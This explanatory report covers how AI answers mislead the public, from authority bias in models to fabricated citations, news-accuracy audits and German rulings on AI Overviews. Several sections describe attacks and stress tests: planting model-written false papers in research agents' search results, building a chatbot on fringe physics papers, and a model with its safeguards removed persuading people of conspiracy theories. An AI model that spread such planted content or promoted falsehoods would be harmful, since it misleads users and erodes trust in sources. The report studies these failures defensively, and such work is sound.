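A model can't contact an author's university or ask a colleague whether the author is competent. Like most lay readers, it has to rely on signs of expertise in the text. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested one such sign by adding a line to exam questions in algebra, law and medicine. The line gave a person's rank and preferred answer, but no reasons. For medicine, the ranks ran from first-year student to board-certified physician.

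The test covered 11 open models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters. The clearest results came from a small version of DeepSeek-R1, which got 54.3% of one set of medical questions right when no one endorsed an answer. The table shows how its accuracy changed when someone endorsed a wrong one.

| Who endorsed the wrong answer | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −1.9 |
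| Third-year medical student | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | −35.6 |

The model got fewer than one in five questions right when the prompt included the physician's wrong answer. It was wrong more often, yet its probabilities became more concentrated, which indicates greater confidence. When the physician endorsed the right answer, accuracy rose by 38.1 points, to 92.4%.

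A model that gets barely half the questions right should probably defer to a physician who knows more, as a student would. But anyone can type "board-certified physician", and the model can't check whether the claim is true.

Mammen and colleagues also looked for the bias inside the models. They recorded a model's internal activity on the same answers written in an expert's style and in a beginner's style, with no rank given, and took the difference. Subtracting this difference from the model's activity made it less likely to follow an expert's wrong answer. This suggests that models process an expert's title and an expert's writing style in partly the same way. If so, a professional style would make models more likely to trust a fake paper.

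The study is seriously limited, however, because the researchers read off the models' probabilities for the answer letters and did not let them write anything, so the "reasoning" models among the 11 had no chance to reason. On algebra, no model got more than 36% right, and several were close to guessing. One of them, Qwen-2.5-14B, scored higher when a professor endorsed a wrong answer than when there was no endorsement, which suggests that its starting score was unreliable. The pattern across ranks is still fairly consistent, but the size of the effect may be quite different in a current chatbot that works through the question first.

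### One false document in a research report

Deep research agents have time to check, and their repeated searches should turn up some evidence against a false paper. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues tested this with 100 research tasks in July 2026.

For each task, the researchers chose a false conclusion and had a model write supporting documents in the style of papers, news articles, blogs or social media posts. In a pilot version, for example, the false conclusion for a question about Chinese finance was that trust companies would become the fastest-growing part of the industry. The researchers placed the documents only in the systems' own search results, so nothing false went onto the public web. They then counted the reports that endorsed the false conclusion, excluding those that only mentioned it or rejected it.

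Two open-source systems, each running on three different models, never reached the false conclusions without the documents. With one document, the systems adopted those conclusions in an average of 54.7% of reports. The rate rose only to 58.3% with five.

The next table compares kinds of document, with three documents per task. The middle column is an average over the six open-source combinations.

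| Style and apparent authority of the source | Open-source systems | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, high authority | 61.0% | 54% |
| Paper, medium authority | 57.7% | 46% |
| Paper, low authority | 46.2% | 8% |
| Blog, high authority | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article, high authority | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post, high authority | 37.5% | 28% |

For the open-source systems, the format mattered more than the institution. The same false claim was much more persuasive as a paper (61.0%) than as a post (37.5%), though the papers may have given more detail, which could explain part of the gap. Gemini was more sensitive to the institution and rejected nearly all the papers from obscure institutions.

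A model had generated the institutions along with the documents, and an authoritative name is as easy to invent as a modest one. Preferring the source with the more authoritative name was therefore not the good judgement it sounds like. In the pilot, "Global Wealth Dynamics Institute" was a high-authority name and "Daily Wealth Watch Blog" a low-authority one.

Most troubling, the models could recognise these documents as false. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with web search had each checked it and classified it as misleading. Three of the five were the models that ran the open-source systems, yet these three often used the same documents when their task was to write a report. The *Cureus* paper's citation of bixonimania is similar, since anyone asked to look for a joke could surely have spotted it.

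The systems also adopted the false conclusion far more often when they encountered the documents late in their research. They adopted it in 40.5% of reports when they encountered the documents at the start, and in 85.5% when they encountered them just before writing. After an early encounter, later searches could still turn up something better. The documents' position in the search results hardly mattered. Adding an instruction to verify evidence helped, but one of the open-source systems still adopted the false conclusion in 37 to 57% of its reports, depending on the model.

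These rates don't carry over directly to everyday use. The researchers made sure that the documents were relevant and available to the system, but on the open web a false paper is one source among many and may never come up. Gemini received the documents as local files, because outsiders can't alter its search results, and a system has some reason to trust a file that its user has supplied. Some of the false conclusions also concerned things that don't exist, so there may have been little evidence against them to find. The experiment does show that once a professional-looking falsehood is among the sources, a long research process often fails to remove it.

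### Chatbots built on fringe physics

Collins and colleagues built chatbots meant to give fringe answers. In November 2025, they used a standard feature of ChatGPT 5.1 that lets people supply their own documents and instructions. The documents came from viXra, an online archive of alternative views that mainstream physicists mostly reject. Two physicists on the team picked ten papers on gravitational waves and ten on the fine-structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism. Then they put the same questions to these chatbots and to unmodified ChatGPT, and marked the full answers out of ten.

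Unmodified ChatGPT averaged about 7.8 on both topics, and neither physicist scored any of its answers below 6. The fringe version averaged 1.4 on gravitational waves. On the first four questions about the fine-structure constant, it received only zeros and ones.

One of the questions was whether a deeper law of physics explains the fine-structure constant. The physicists' answer was "we don't know yet". The fringe chatbot answered yes, and added that researchers "across the literature" consistently take this view. That literature consisted of ten papers, which derive the constant from such different things as the packing of spheres, knots in space and the mathematics of chaos. The chatbot presented these rival theories as a consensus, and in another answer described the various formulas as "mutually consistent". A reader without a physics degree would find this error hard to detect.

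The demonstration proves less than it first appears to. The chatbots were told to treat the ten papers as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work, and they did so. The low marks therefore reflect instruction-following more than a tendency to accept false claims. The unmodified version is better evidence about ordinary use, and it mostly gave the mainstream answer even though viXra is public.

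Collins and colleagues also didn't test the answers on lay readers. They infer that the public would be fooled, since the text was fluent and the non-physicists on their own team couldn't tell the difference. That is probably right, given how poorly laypeople did with medical answers in the experiments by Shekar and colleagues. The two markers had also chosen the papers and written the questions, but the gaps are so large that a stricter marking scheme would hardly have reversed the result.

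Collins and colleagues needed only about ten hours per topic to choose the papers and a few more hours for the rest of the setup, with no access to the model's training. They see no reason to think that anyone has encountered a chatbot like theirs. But someone who did would have no way of knowing what lay behind the answers, because users can't see the setup.

### Conspiracy theories in AI Overviews

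An ordinary search can also produce an AI answer that leans towards a fringe view, even when no one has tampered with the system. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, 2026) describes a week of Google searches in January 2026 about "chemtrails" and the "15-minute city". The chemtrails theory holds that aircraft trails are part of a secret programme to change the weather or climate. The 15-minute city is an urban planning idea that puts daily needs within a short distance of home, but some people believe it is a plot to monitor and confine residents.

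The researchers compared neutral searches with ones that a believer might type, such as "15 minute city segregation". When a search hinted at a conspiracy theory, the AI overviews usually debunked it, though often with little more than the word "misinformation". They handled chemtrails well, but 12.5% of the overviews on 15-minute cities presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate.

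The difference between the topics fits the idea of a data void. The chemtrail theory dates from the 1990s, and Google demoted problematic results about it after researchers complained in 2015. The theory about 15-minute cities is newer, so there has been less time to refute each version of it. Cheon's test of small models found almost no false balance, but it used climate change, vaccines and evolution, topics on which false claims have been rebutted for decades.

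Some of the 12.5% may depend on the researchers' judgment. In the Australian study's example, a search for "15 minute cities versus smart cities control" returned an overview that mentioned critics who worry about the line "between convenience and surveillance". How much data a city should collect about its residents is a fair question, even if there is no globalist plot, and another researcher might have classified that overview as balanced. The study also covered only two topics in one week, which is too little to establish a rate for conspiracy theories in general.

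Google replied that overviews, like traditional search, try to match web content to the words in the query. This matching is part of the problem, because people who search in a conspiracy theory's vocabulary get pages that share it. The ordinary results also linked to YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories. But readers can recognize a Facebook post in a list of links, whereas an overview puts its content into the same neutral prose as everything else.

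### When AI wrote the source

An AI answer may also rely on a page that another model wrote. Allaham and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran the pages cited in the answers through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text. Pangram classified about 16% of the cited pages as AI-generated. All four systems cited such pages, and the share was highest for questions about the environment.

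AI-written pages are a concern mainly because they may not be independent sources. When a chatbot links to a page to support a claim, a reader will assume that somebody looked into the matter separately. If a model wrote that page, perhaps from the same few documents, the link adds no new evidence. The 16% is not an error rate, since a page written by AI can be accurate and detection programs make mistakes in both directions.

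The supply of sources may also be getting worse. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite research showing that reputable news sites are more likely than misinformation sites to block the programs that collect pages for AI companies. Publishers have good commercial reasons to block these programs, but each reputable site that does so leaves less careful sites with a larger share of the remaining text. The audit covered only English questions relevant to the United States. Data voids are probably larger in languages with less text online.

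### References to papers that don't exist

Bixonimania began with real documents about a fake disease. More often, a model cites a document that doesn't exist, and an author copies the reference into a manuscript. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a test in which Linardon and colleagues had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, write six reviews on mental health topics. Of its 176 citations, 35 were to papers that didn't exist, and another 64 were to real papers but had errors in the details.

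Errors in a citation's details are a nuisance, but a reader can usually still find the paper. Citing an invented paper gives a claim false authority and makes a study that nobody conducted look like part of the evidence.

In May 2025 the news outlet NOTUS found that at least seven sources cited in the Trump administration's *Make America Healthy Again* report, on the health of American children, did not appear to exist. The report credited one to the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, who said she hadn't written it. The White House blamed formatting problems and issued a corrected version. It did not say that anyone had used AI, but the *Washington Post* found traces of OpenAI's software in some reference links.

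AI's involvement is clearer in an Australian case. The consulting firm Deloitte charged the government about A$440,000 to review the computer system used to penalise people on unemployment benefits. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee, and the corrected version disclosed the use of GPT-4o. The government department said the recommendations hadn't changed.

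That may be true, and the High Court reasoned similarly about the prosecutor's nonexistent case. But references are supposed to let a reader check where a recommendation came from. If the recommendations stay the same when the references turn out to be fake, the references can't have supported them much.

In both cases outsiders checked the references because the reports mattered politically. Most scientific papers get less scrutiny. The best current estimate of how common the problem is comes from Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University, who used AI to check the references in nearly 2.5 million papers from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), these are the shares of papers that cited at least one paper that didn't exist:

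| Year of publication | Papers with an invented reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| 2026 (first seven weeks) | 1 in 277 |

The rate is still low, at about 0.4% of papers, but it rose roughly tenfold in a little over two years. The sharpest increase came in mid-2024, as AI writing tools were spreading. It is hard to think of another cause for such a steep rise, but this doesn't prove that AI wrote any particular reference, since people have always garbled citations and sometimes made them up. The AI that did the sorting had to tell invented papers from real ones with abbreviated or misspelled titles, and may have made some mistakes.

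An invented reference can spread beyond the paper it first appeared in, because authors often copy references from one another. Once the title appears in several reference lists, the invented paper begins to seem real but hard to find. AI models can also learn the title from those lists. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

The estimate also leaves out references to real documents whose contents are false. The *Cureus* paper on dark circles would have passed the check, because its fourth reference gave the correct title of a real preprint and a working link to it.

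## What happens to public understanding and trust?

An error in an AI answer misleads only the readers who believe it, and readers ignore or forget a lot of what they read. But an error can also do damage when readers spot it, because they may blame the newspaper or journal that the answer cited. Researchers have studied some of the four possible effects much more than others.

| Possible effect | What researchers have measured | What remains a prediction |
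|---|---|---|
| People hold more false beliefs | Experiments, with results in both directions | Any change in the population as a whole |
| People hold beliefs with too much confidence | Experiments on readers, and surveys of how confident people say they are | Any change in the population as a whole |
| People trust a named source less after an AI error | What people say they would do | Whether they do it |
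| People trust all information less | Nothing that isolates the effect of AI | The effect itself |

### Do people end up with more false beliefs?

The best-known experiments found that talking to an AI made people believe fewer falsehoods. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds, responding to each person's evidence. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated.

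Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect remained two months later. A professional fact-checker reviewed 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading. In a follow-up by Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), the conversations also reduced belief when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so the arguments seem to have mattered more than any special trust in AI.

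A 20% fall in belief would take someone from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, which means many participants still leaned towards the theory afterwards. The model also had instructions to debunk the theory, and people who believe in a conspiracy theory don't usually ask a chatbot to talk them out of it.

Costello and colleagues later tested whether AI could also increase belief in conspiracy theories, in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026). GPT-4o argued for or against a theory that participants were unsure about. With its safeguards removed, the model increased belief about as effectively as it reduced belief, and the standard version produced similar results. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and a later corrective conversation reversed the new beliefs.

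These experiments show what a model can do under instruction, but the effect on the public depends more on what chatbots do when nobody has told them which side to take. A recent test of this was fairly reassuring. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, wrote questions based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked these narratives and were less likely than search engines to spread them uncritically. AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots.

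*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that every chatbot tested caught the falsehood when asked why Ukraine had bombed a thousand-year-old monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled in June. The test used only 30 questions, six chatbots and four search engines, and it graded the answers without measuring what readers believed. Propaganda that NewsGuard already tracks is also likely to have corrections online, unlike bixonimania before the hoax was revealed.

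Even accurate answers may not help readers much. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), DeVerna, Yan, Yang and Menczer showed people political headlines with fact-checks by an early version of ChatGPT. The model identified 90% of the false headlines, but its verdicts did not make people significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks by humans did. When the model wrongly called a true headline false, people believed it less, and when it was unsure about a false headline, they believed it more. The second result suggests that more hedging may not solve the problem.

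### Harm that leaves no record

None of these experiments can show how many people chatbots have misled or corrected in daily life. In *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, the same four researchers (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) argue that nobody can currently find this out for health, and that most of the harm is invisible to doctors, regulators and researchers.

They first point out that other kinds of health advice leave records. A doctor's advice goes into the patient's chart, an injury from a medicine can lead to an adverse-event report, and a regulator can look up a misleading advertisement. Only the company that runs a chatbot can see its users' conversations, and outside researchers have no way to collect them. If someone runs an open model on their own computer, no company sees what it wrote.

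Patients are also unlikely to complain, because confident text gives them no hint that anything went wrong. Someone a chatbot wrongly reassured may get a diagnosis months later and never connect the delay to the chatbot. On social media, people may not know that a model wrote the health claim they are reading.

DeVerna and colleagues open with the case of a man who poisoned himself with bromide. They overstate the evidence by writing that he was following ChatGPT's advice. His doctors, whom they then quote, said they would "never be able to know with certainty" what it had told him.

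The argument affects every estimate of harm. Suppose that $H$ people come to harm and that a fraction $r$ of their cases reach a public record. The number of recorded cases is then

$$R = r \times H$$

Researchers can count the recorded injuries, but they don't know what fraction of all injuries gets recorded. Ten recorded injuries would mean 100 in total if a tenth were recorded, and 100,000 if only one in 10,000 were. The count is therefore a minimum, assuming AI caused the recorded injuries.

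Trends are just as hard to interpret. After the publicity about bromide, more doctors may have started asking patients about chatbots, which would raise the number of reported cases even if the harm stayed the same. Comparisons between fields are unreliable too. Invented court cases are discovered relatively often because opponents look for them, so the long list of legal incidents doesn't show that AI does more damage in law than in medicine.

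Recorded cases are also unrepresentative. Doctors write case reports about bizarre poisonings but usually not about late diagnoses. DeVerna and colleagues add that people who face language barriers or lack reliable care are among the most exposed to AI health advice, yet are less likely to appear in studies or attend follow-up appointments. The groups harmed most may therefore have the smallest share of their cases recorded.

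Tests of AI answers avoid some of these problems, but they measure how often an answer is bad under test conditions, not how many people receive such an answer and act on it. Multiplying a test's error rate by the number of people who ask chatbots about health would therefore produce a large but unreliable figure.

The fact that this harm is hard to see doesn't mean it is large. The benefits are just as hard to count, so we can't tell from the available records whether the net effect is good or bad. The problem also isn't entirely new, since a relative's bad advice leaves no record either. Chatbot users can at least reopen many of their conversations and show them to a doctor.

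Independent researchers can measure some of the consequences, although DeVerna and colleagues write that none can. Bean and colleagues measured what people decided after using a chatbot, though the illnesses were imaginary. A hospital could ask every patient with a late diagnosis whether they had consulted a chatbot. But the companies that run the chatbots have by far the best evidence, and outsiders can't examine it.

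### How much do people trust the answers, and do they check?

Researchers can use surveys to ask people how far they trust AI answers and what they do after reading them, but not to count injuries. The main recent sources are the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of this year's *Digital News Report*; two health polls by KFF (2026); and Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026).

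| Survey | Dates and sample | What people were reporting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute | Published June 2026, 48 markets | Trust in news from AI chatbots | 20% of everyone, 44% of chatbot users, 17% of non-users |
| Reuters Institute | Same survey, 27 markets | "Always or often" clicking through from a chatbot to the original news source | 4% of everyone |
| KFF | 24 February to 2 March 2026, 1,343 US adults | Trusting AI "a great deal" or "a fair amount" for reliable health information | 69% of those who had used it for physical health, 18% of those who had not |
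| KFF | Same survey | Seeing a doctor or other provider after using AI for physical health | 58% of users |
| KFF | 7 to 31 May 2026, 2,480 US adults | Being very or somewhat confident of telling true from false AI health information | 56% of everyone, 69% of monthly users |
| Pew | 17 to 23 February 2026, US adults | Whether they "ever read AI summaries at the top of a search engine result" | 60% yes, 30% no, 10% not sure |

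The 4% who click through, a figure The Decoder also reports, is a percentage of all respondents, most of whom never get news from a chatbot. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 9% got news from one. So roughly four in ten chatbot news users say they always or often go to the original source, about the same as the 44% of chatbot users who trust the news they get from chatbots.

People probably exaggerate how often they check, as the Reuters Institute warns. Their behavior on Google looks very different from what they report. Pew researchers quoted in *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic* found that people clicked a link inside an AI summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

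The 1% isn't directly comparable with the four in ten, because it counts visits and covers every kind of search. Many people looking up a film star's age have no reason to click. Google also shows summaries more often for questions, which are easier to answer without a click, so the summaries may not account for the whole gap between 8% and 15%. Even so, a click rate of 1% suggests that the public doesn't routinely check sources.

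Among people who used AI for physical health advice, 58% later saw a professional, but KFF didn't ask whether they went to check the AI's answer. Many were probably already considering an appointment, since 41% of AI health users said a major reason for using it was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. For mental health, only 42% of users followed up with a professional. Among all adults under 30, 21% had used AI for physical health advice and then not followed up, about twice the share among older adults.

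Not following up can be perfectly sensible. Someone who asks what a normal cholesterol level is doesn't need a doctor to confirm it.

The later poll by KFF (2026) comes closest to measuring overconfidence. Among people who use AI for health information at least once a month, 69% were confident that they could tell true from false, compared with 51% of people who rarely or never do. KFF didn't test whether they could. In the experiments on readers, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, so many of the 69% may be overconfident. Confirming that would require measuring confidence and ability in the same people.

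KFF's summary also suggests that this confidence may explain why few social media and AI users verify what they read. The poll has verification figures only for people who get health information from social media, not AI, and 36% of them check with a doctor every time or most of the time.

All these percentages depend heavily on the question asked. Ofcom's *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* (2026) reports that about 20% of UK adults use AI tools for news. According to Press Gazette, the *Digital News Report* puts weekly use of chatbots for news in the UK at 4%. Both figures may well be right, since the second covers only weekly use of chatbots and the first seems to be broader.

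In the nine countries covered by the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, from Finland to Argentina, 38% of people had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that only 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI. People may apply a stricter standard to a news article than to an answer they asked for, though both can come from the same model.

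### A narrower view of what experts think

People can also overestimate how much of a subject they have seen. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) describes three related illusions that AI tools could encourage, though it is about scientists, not the public. Scientists may think they understand something more deeply than they do. They may think they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit the tools. And they may think a tool's output is free of any point of view, although it reflects the tool's data and the views of its makers.

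Messeri and Crockett argue that science could become a monoculture if most of a field relied on similar tools. A farm that grows a single crop can be very productive until a disease kills that crop. Researchers in a scientific field in the same position might produce more papers while understanding less, with few people left who work differently enough to notice.

This argument didn't rest on an experiment, but there is now some evidence for part of it. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but AI-assisted research covered a roughly 5% narrower range of topics. That narrowing is modest, much of the AI was specialised software rather than chatbots, and scientists may use AI most in fields that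 already have plenty of data.

The concern extends to the public only if people rely on a few models, those models give similar answers, and readers mistake the answers for the full range of expert opinion. The first condition is plainly true, given how many people use ChatGPT and Google.

Good evidence supports the second as well. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

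The evidence is weakest for the last step, the effect on public understanding and trust. In *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning*, Melumad and Yun (2025) had people learn about a topic from either an AI summary or web links and then write advice about it. Across experiments with more than 10,000 participants, those who used AI summaries wrote shorter and less original advice, even when the underlying facts were the same. This shows that their knowledge was shallower, but not that they misjudged how much experts agreed.

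The Decoder reports a nearly opposite worry, that personalised answers will splinter public debate instead of giving everybody the same answer. In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), Sharma, Liao and Xiao found that people asked more one-sided questions when searching with a conversational AI than with ordinary web search. DeepTRACE found that opposite questions often got opposite one-sided reports. Each person could end up with a narrow view while the public stayed as divided as before.

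Chatbots can also broaden people's views. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 42% of chatbot news users asked follow-up questions, and 35% said they used AI partly to pull together stories from different outlets. Ordinary search also narrowed what people read, since millions read the same Wikipedia article or top result.

DeVerna and colleagues mention a more deliberate threat, in which groups of AI agents pose as many independent people who all make the same health claim. This would fake a consensus among the public rather than among experts. Claims about how well this would work on a large scale are still predictions.

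### How often assistants got the news wrong

An AI error can make readers lose trust in a source only if the AI answer attributes the error to that source. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, shows that this was common in mid-2025. The study involved 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages.

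Each broadcaster put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. The questions came from real audiences and included "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing and context, and for whether they separated opinion from fact and whether they contained opinions added by the chatbot.

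| Assistant | Answers with any significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Including minor problems, 81% of the answers had something wrong with them. Significant accuracy problems were much less common, at 20%, and ranged only from 18% to 22% across the assistants. Gemini's poor sourcing raised the overall share of answers with a significant problem of any kind, which averaged about 34% for the other three assistants.

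The full title of the EBU's press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) adds that this happened 45% of the time, which overstates the finding. The 45% includes answers that got the story right but gave no usable source, which is a fault but not a misrepresentation of the news.

Some of the factual errors were serious. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current Pope after his death, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date he died. When two broadcasters asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that they hadn't been, and suggested to one that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the space station instead of the planned eight days, so a user who trusted Gemini would have replaced a true belief with a false one.

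The Georgian broadcaster GPB listed "fabricated or assumed consensus" among the faults it saw behind the confident tone. This is the failure most relevant to public understanding, but the study has no count of how often it happened, so the finding remains one broadcaster's impression.

The study's design probably made sourcing look worse than it is in ordinary use. Every prompt included a request to use the broadcaster's material where possible. Most users wouldn't make that request, and it gave the assistant more chances to misquote the broadcaster. The journalists were also judging how the assistant had used their own employer's work.

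The assistants were already improving. In the BBC's ratings alone, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later. The first round used paid versions of some assistants and the second used free ones, so the products may have improved by more than that. The samples were small, with 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second.

The EBU said it wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it doesn't seem to have repeated the full study in 2026. In July, when the EBU called for AI companies to be accountable for accuracy, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures. During the study, ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o and Gemini's ran on 2.5 Flash. OpenAI and Google have since released several newer generations, so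 the 45% should not be quoted as a current error rate.

### Who gets the blame?

When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini relied on one of the station's comedy segments, including a lewd joke, and presented it as serious reporting. A listener who read that answer might reasonably have thought less of Radio France.

The EBU and BBC report that, in BBC research published alongside the study, 42% of UK adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of it contained errors. People held both the AI company and the news brand responsible for the errors. Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences*, based on an online survey of 2,000 people in the UK, also reports that people hold media brands directly responsible, even though 63% look to government and independent regulators to govern AI.

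Readers who blame the news brand for an error usually can't tell whether it came from the publisher or the AI unless they open the original article, and few do. Some errors do start with the publisher, but the blame seems unfair when the AI alone made the mistake.

The 42% is what people predict about themselves. They may forget an error quickly or not notice it at all, in which case their trust won't change. Someone who does notice might keep trusting the BBC and stop trusting the chatbot. A simple experiment could test this by showing people an AI summary with an error attributed to a real broadcaster, telling only some of them about the error, and comparing the two groups' trust in the broadcaster a month later.

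Reeves (2026) argues in *AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite*, a comment piece for a news industry website, that a publisher's name can also make an AI answer more convincing. That fits the experiments in which links raised trust. If both effects are real, publishers are in a poor position, because their reputation makes a chatbot's answers more believable and they share the blame when those answers are wrong.

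The same BBC research found that just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, completely trust AI to produce accurate summaries of information. In the *Digital News Report*, only 6% of people in the UK said they trusted answers from AI chatbots. The gap is very large, even allowing for the different questions. People may think of summarising as a clerical job that a computer can hardly get wrong, but the experiments on certainty and overgeneralisation show that models often change the meaning of what they summarise.

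### Trusting nothing

The broadest fear is that people will stop trusting any information. Jean Philip De Tender, the EBU's deputy director general, warned in the press release that people who can't tell which sources are reliable may end up "trusting nothing at all", which could discourage them from taking part in democracy.

Trust in news has fallen to its lowest level since 2015, with 37% of people in the *Digital News Report* now trusting most news most of the time, according to Advanced Television. The article reports this alongside the growth in chatbot use, but the timing alone doesn't show that chatbots caused the decline. Only 10% of people use chatbots for news each week and 1% call AI their main source, so errors in chatbots' news answers can't easily explain much of the decline. Politics, social media and the press's own mistakes are all plausible causes.

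There are signs of unease about AI. Half of UK adults expect it to make online disinformation worse, according to Ipsos. In US research cited by the EBU and BBC, only 24% of people who get news from chatbots found it easy to work out what was true. Some doubt is healthy, and these figures don't show that people distrust everything. The Reuters Institute found that people who click through to a news site from a chatbot are more likely to be verifying something than those who come from search or social media, so distrust of AI could send some readers back to the original reporting.

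The prediction also depends on people finding out they have been misled. In the 2026 experiments by Costello and colleagues, participants rated the model that argued for conspiracy theories more favourably than the one that argued against them, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it.

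## Who is legally responsible for a false AI answer?

The best-known lawsuits over false AI answers have come from the people and companies the answers were about, not from readers who believed them, because someone who never finds out that an answer was false won't sue. Courts already hold lawyers responsible for citing AI-invented cases in their filings, but those rulings don't settle what the company behind the AI owes anyone.

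Legal responsibility depends largely on whether a generated answer is the company's own statement or a display of what others have said. A newspaper is responsible for the articles it prints, while a search engine generally isn't responsible for the pages it lists, at least until somebody complains. An AI search summary resembles both, since it draws on other people's pages but puts their content into new sentences.

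### The Munich ruling

In January 2026 Google showed two AI Overviews to people who searched for Verlagshaus24, a name used by a Munich publishing house, together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The earlier overview began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. Together, they described subscription traps and bills for services after phone calls that never happened, and included advice on what to do.

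The most serious accusations came from material about other companies. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning about one of those companies, which was unrelated to the publisher. Customers had complained online about the publisher itself, for example about not receiving subscriptions they had paid for, but none of the linked pages connected it with the other companies.

The publisher and a subsidiary asked for an injunction, and on 28 May LG München I (2026), a Munich regional court, granted most of it. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains the distinction that decided the case. German courts treat an ordinary search engine as an indirect contributor to any harm, liable only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. The Munich court treated Google as directly responsible, for three main reasons:

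- The overview answered the question in its own words and with its own structure, which goes well beyond listing links.
- It contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages.
- Google chose to offer the system, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

The court also explained why the leniency shown to search engines didn't extend to AI overviews. Earlier judges had worried that the internet would be unusable if search engines had to check every page they listed. But people can navigate the internet with links alone, and Google can compare an overview with its source pages without contacting anyone. If Google were not responsible, the publisher might have had nobody to sue over claims the overviews had added, because no website had made them.

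Google argued that readers could see the links, knew that the content came from other sites, and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a person who makes a false statement isn't excused because readers could disprove it with further research. German courts already apply this rule to magazine covers, where a publisher can be liable for a self-contained false statement even if the article inside corrects it. The court added that the overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. This seems right to me, and it fits the evidence that very few people click on the links in a summary.

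The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggested. It is an interim injunction that forbids Google to repeat particular claims, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation, and it awards no damages. The court left open whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains, because the publisher had complained by letter and web form on 2 February and a similar overview still appeared on 10 February. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an analysis by the intellectual property firm Grünecker, suggests that the duty to investigate complaints may matter more in practice than the question of whose statement the overview was.

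One request the court refused was to stop Google from claiming that the publisher sold subscriptions dishonestly. The court found that neither overview contained that claim. It held that readers might, at most, draw that conclusion, and it would not forbid an opinion that readers form on their own. A patient who concludes from a confident dosage instruction that doctors agree on a treatment is also inferring something the answer doesn't state, so even a strict rule about false statements might not cover that case.

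Google plans to appeal, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). A spokesperson said the case concerned "specific and narrow" errors, not how AI Overviews work in general.

### A Berlin court sees it differently

Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026) took nearly the opposite view of how users understand AI answers. A perfume company had sued Google because its AI search features named cheap imitations of the company's brands when users asked for "scent twins". The court dismissed the claim. It held that a reasonably attentive user sees an AI Overview as a new format for search results and doesn't expect Google to create content of its own.

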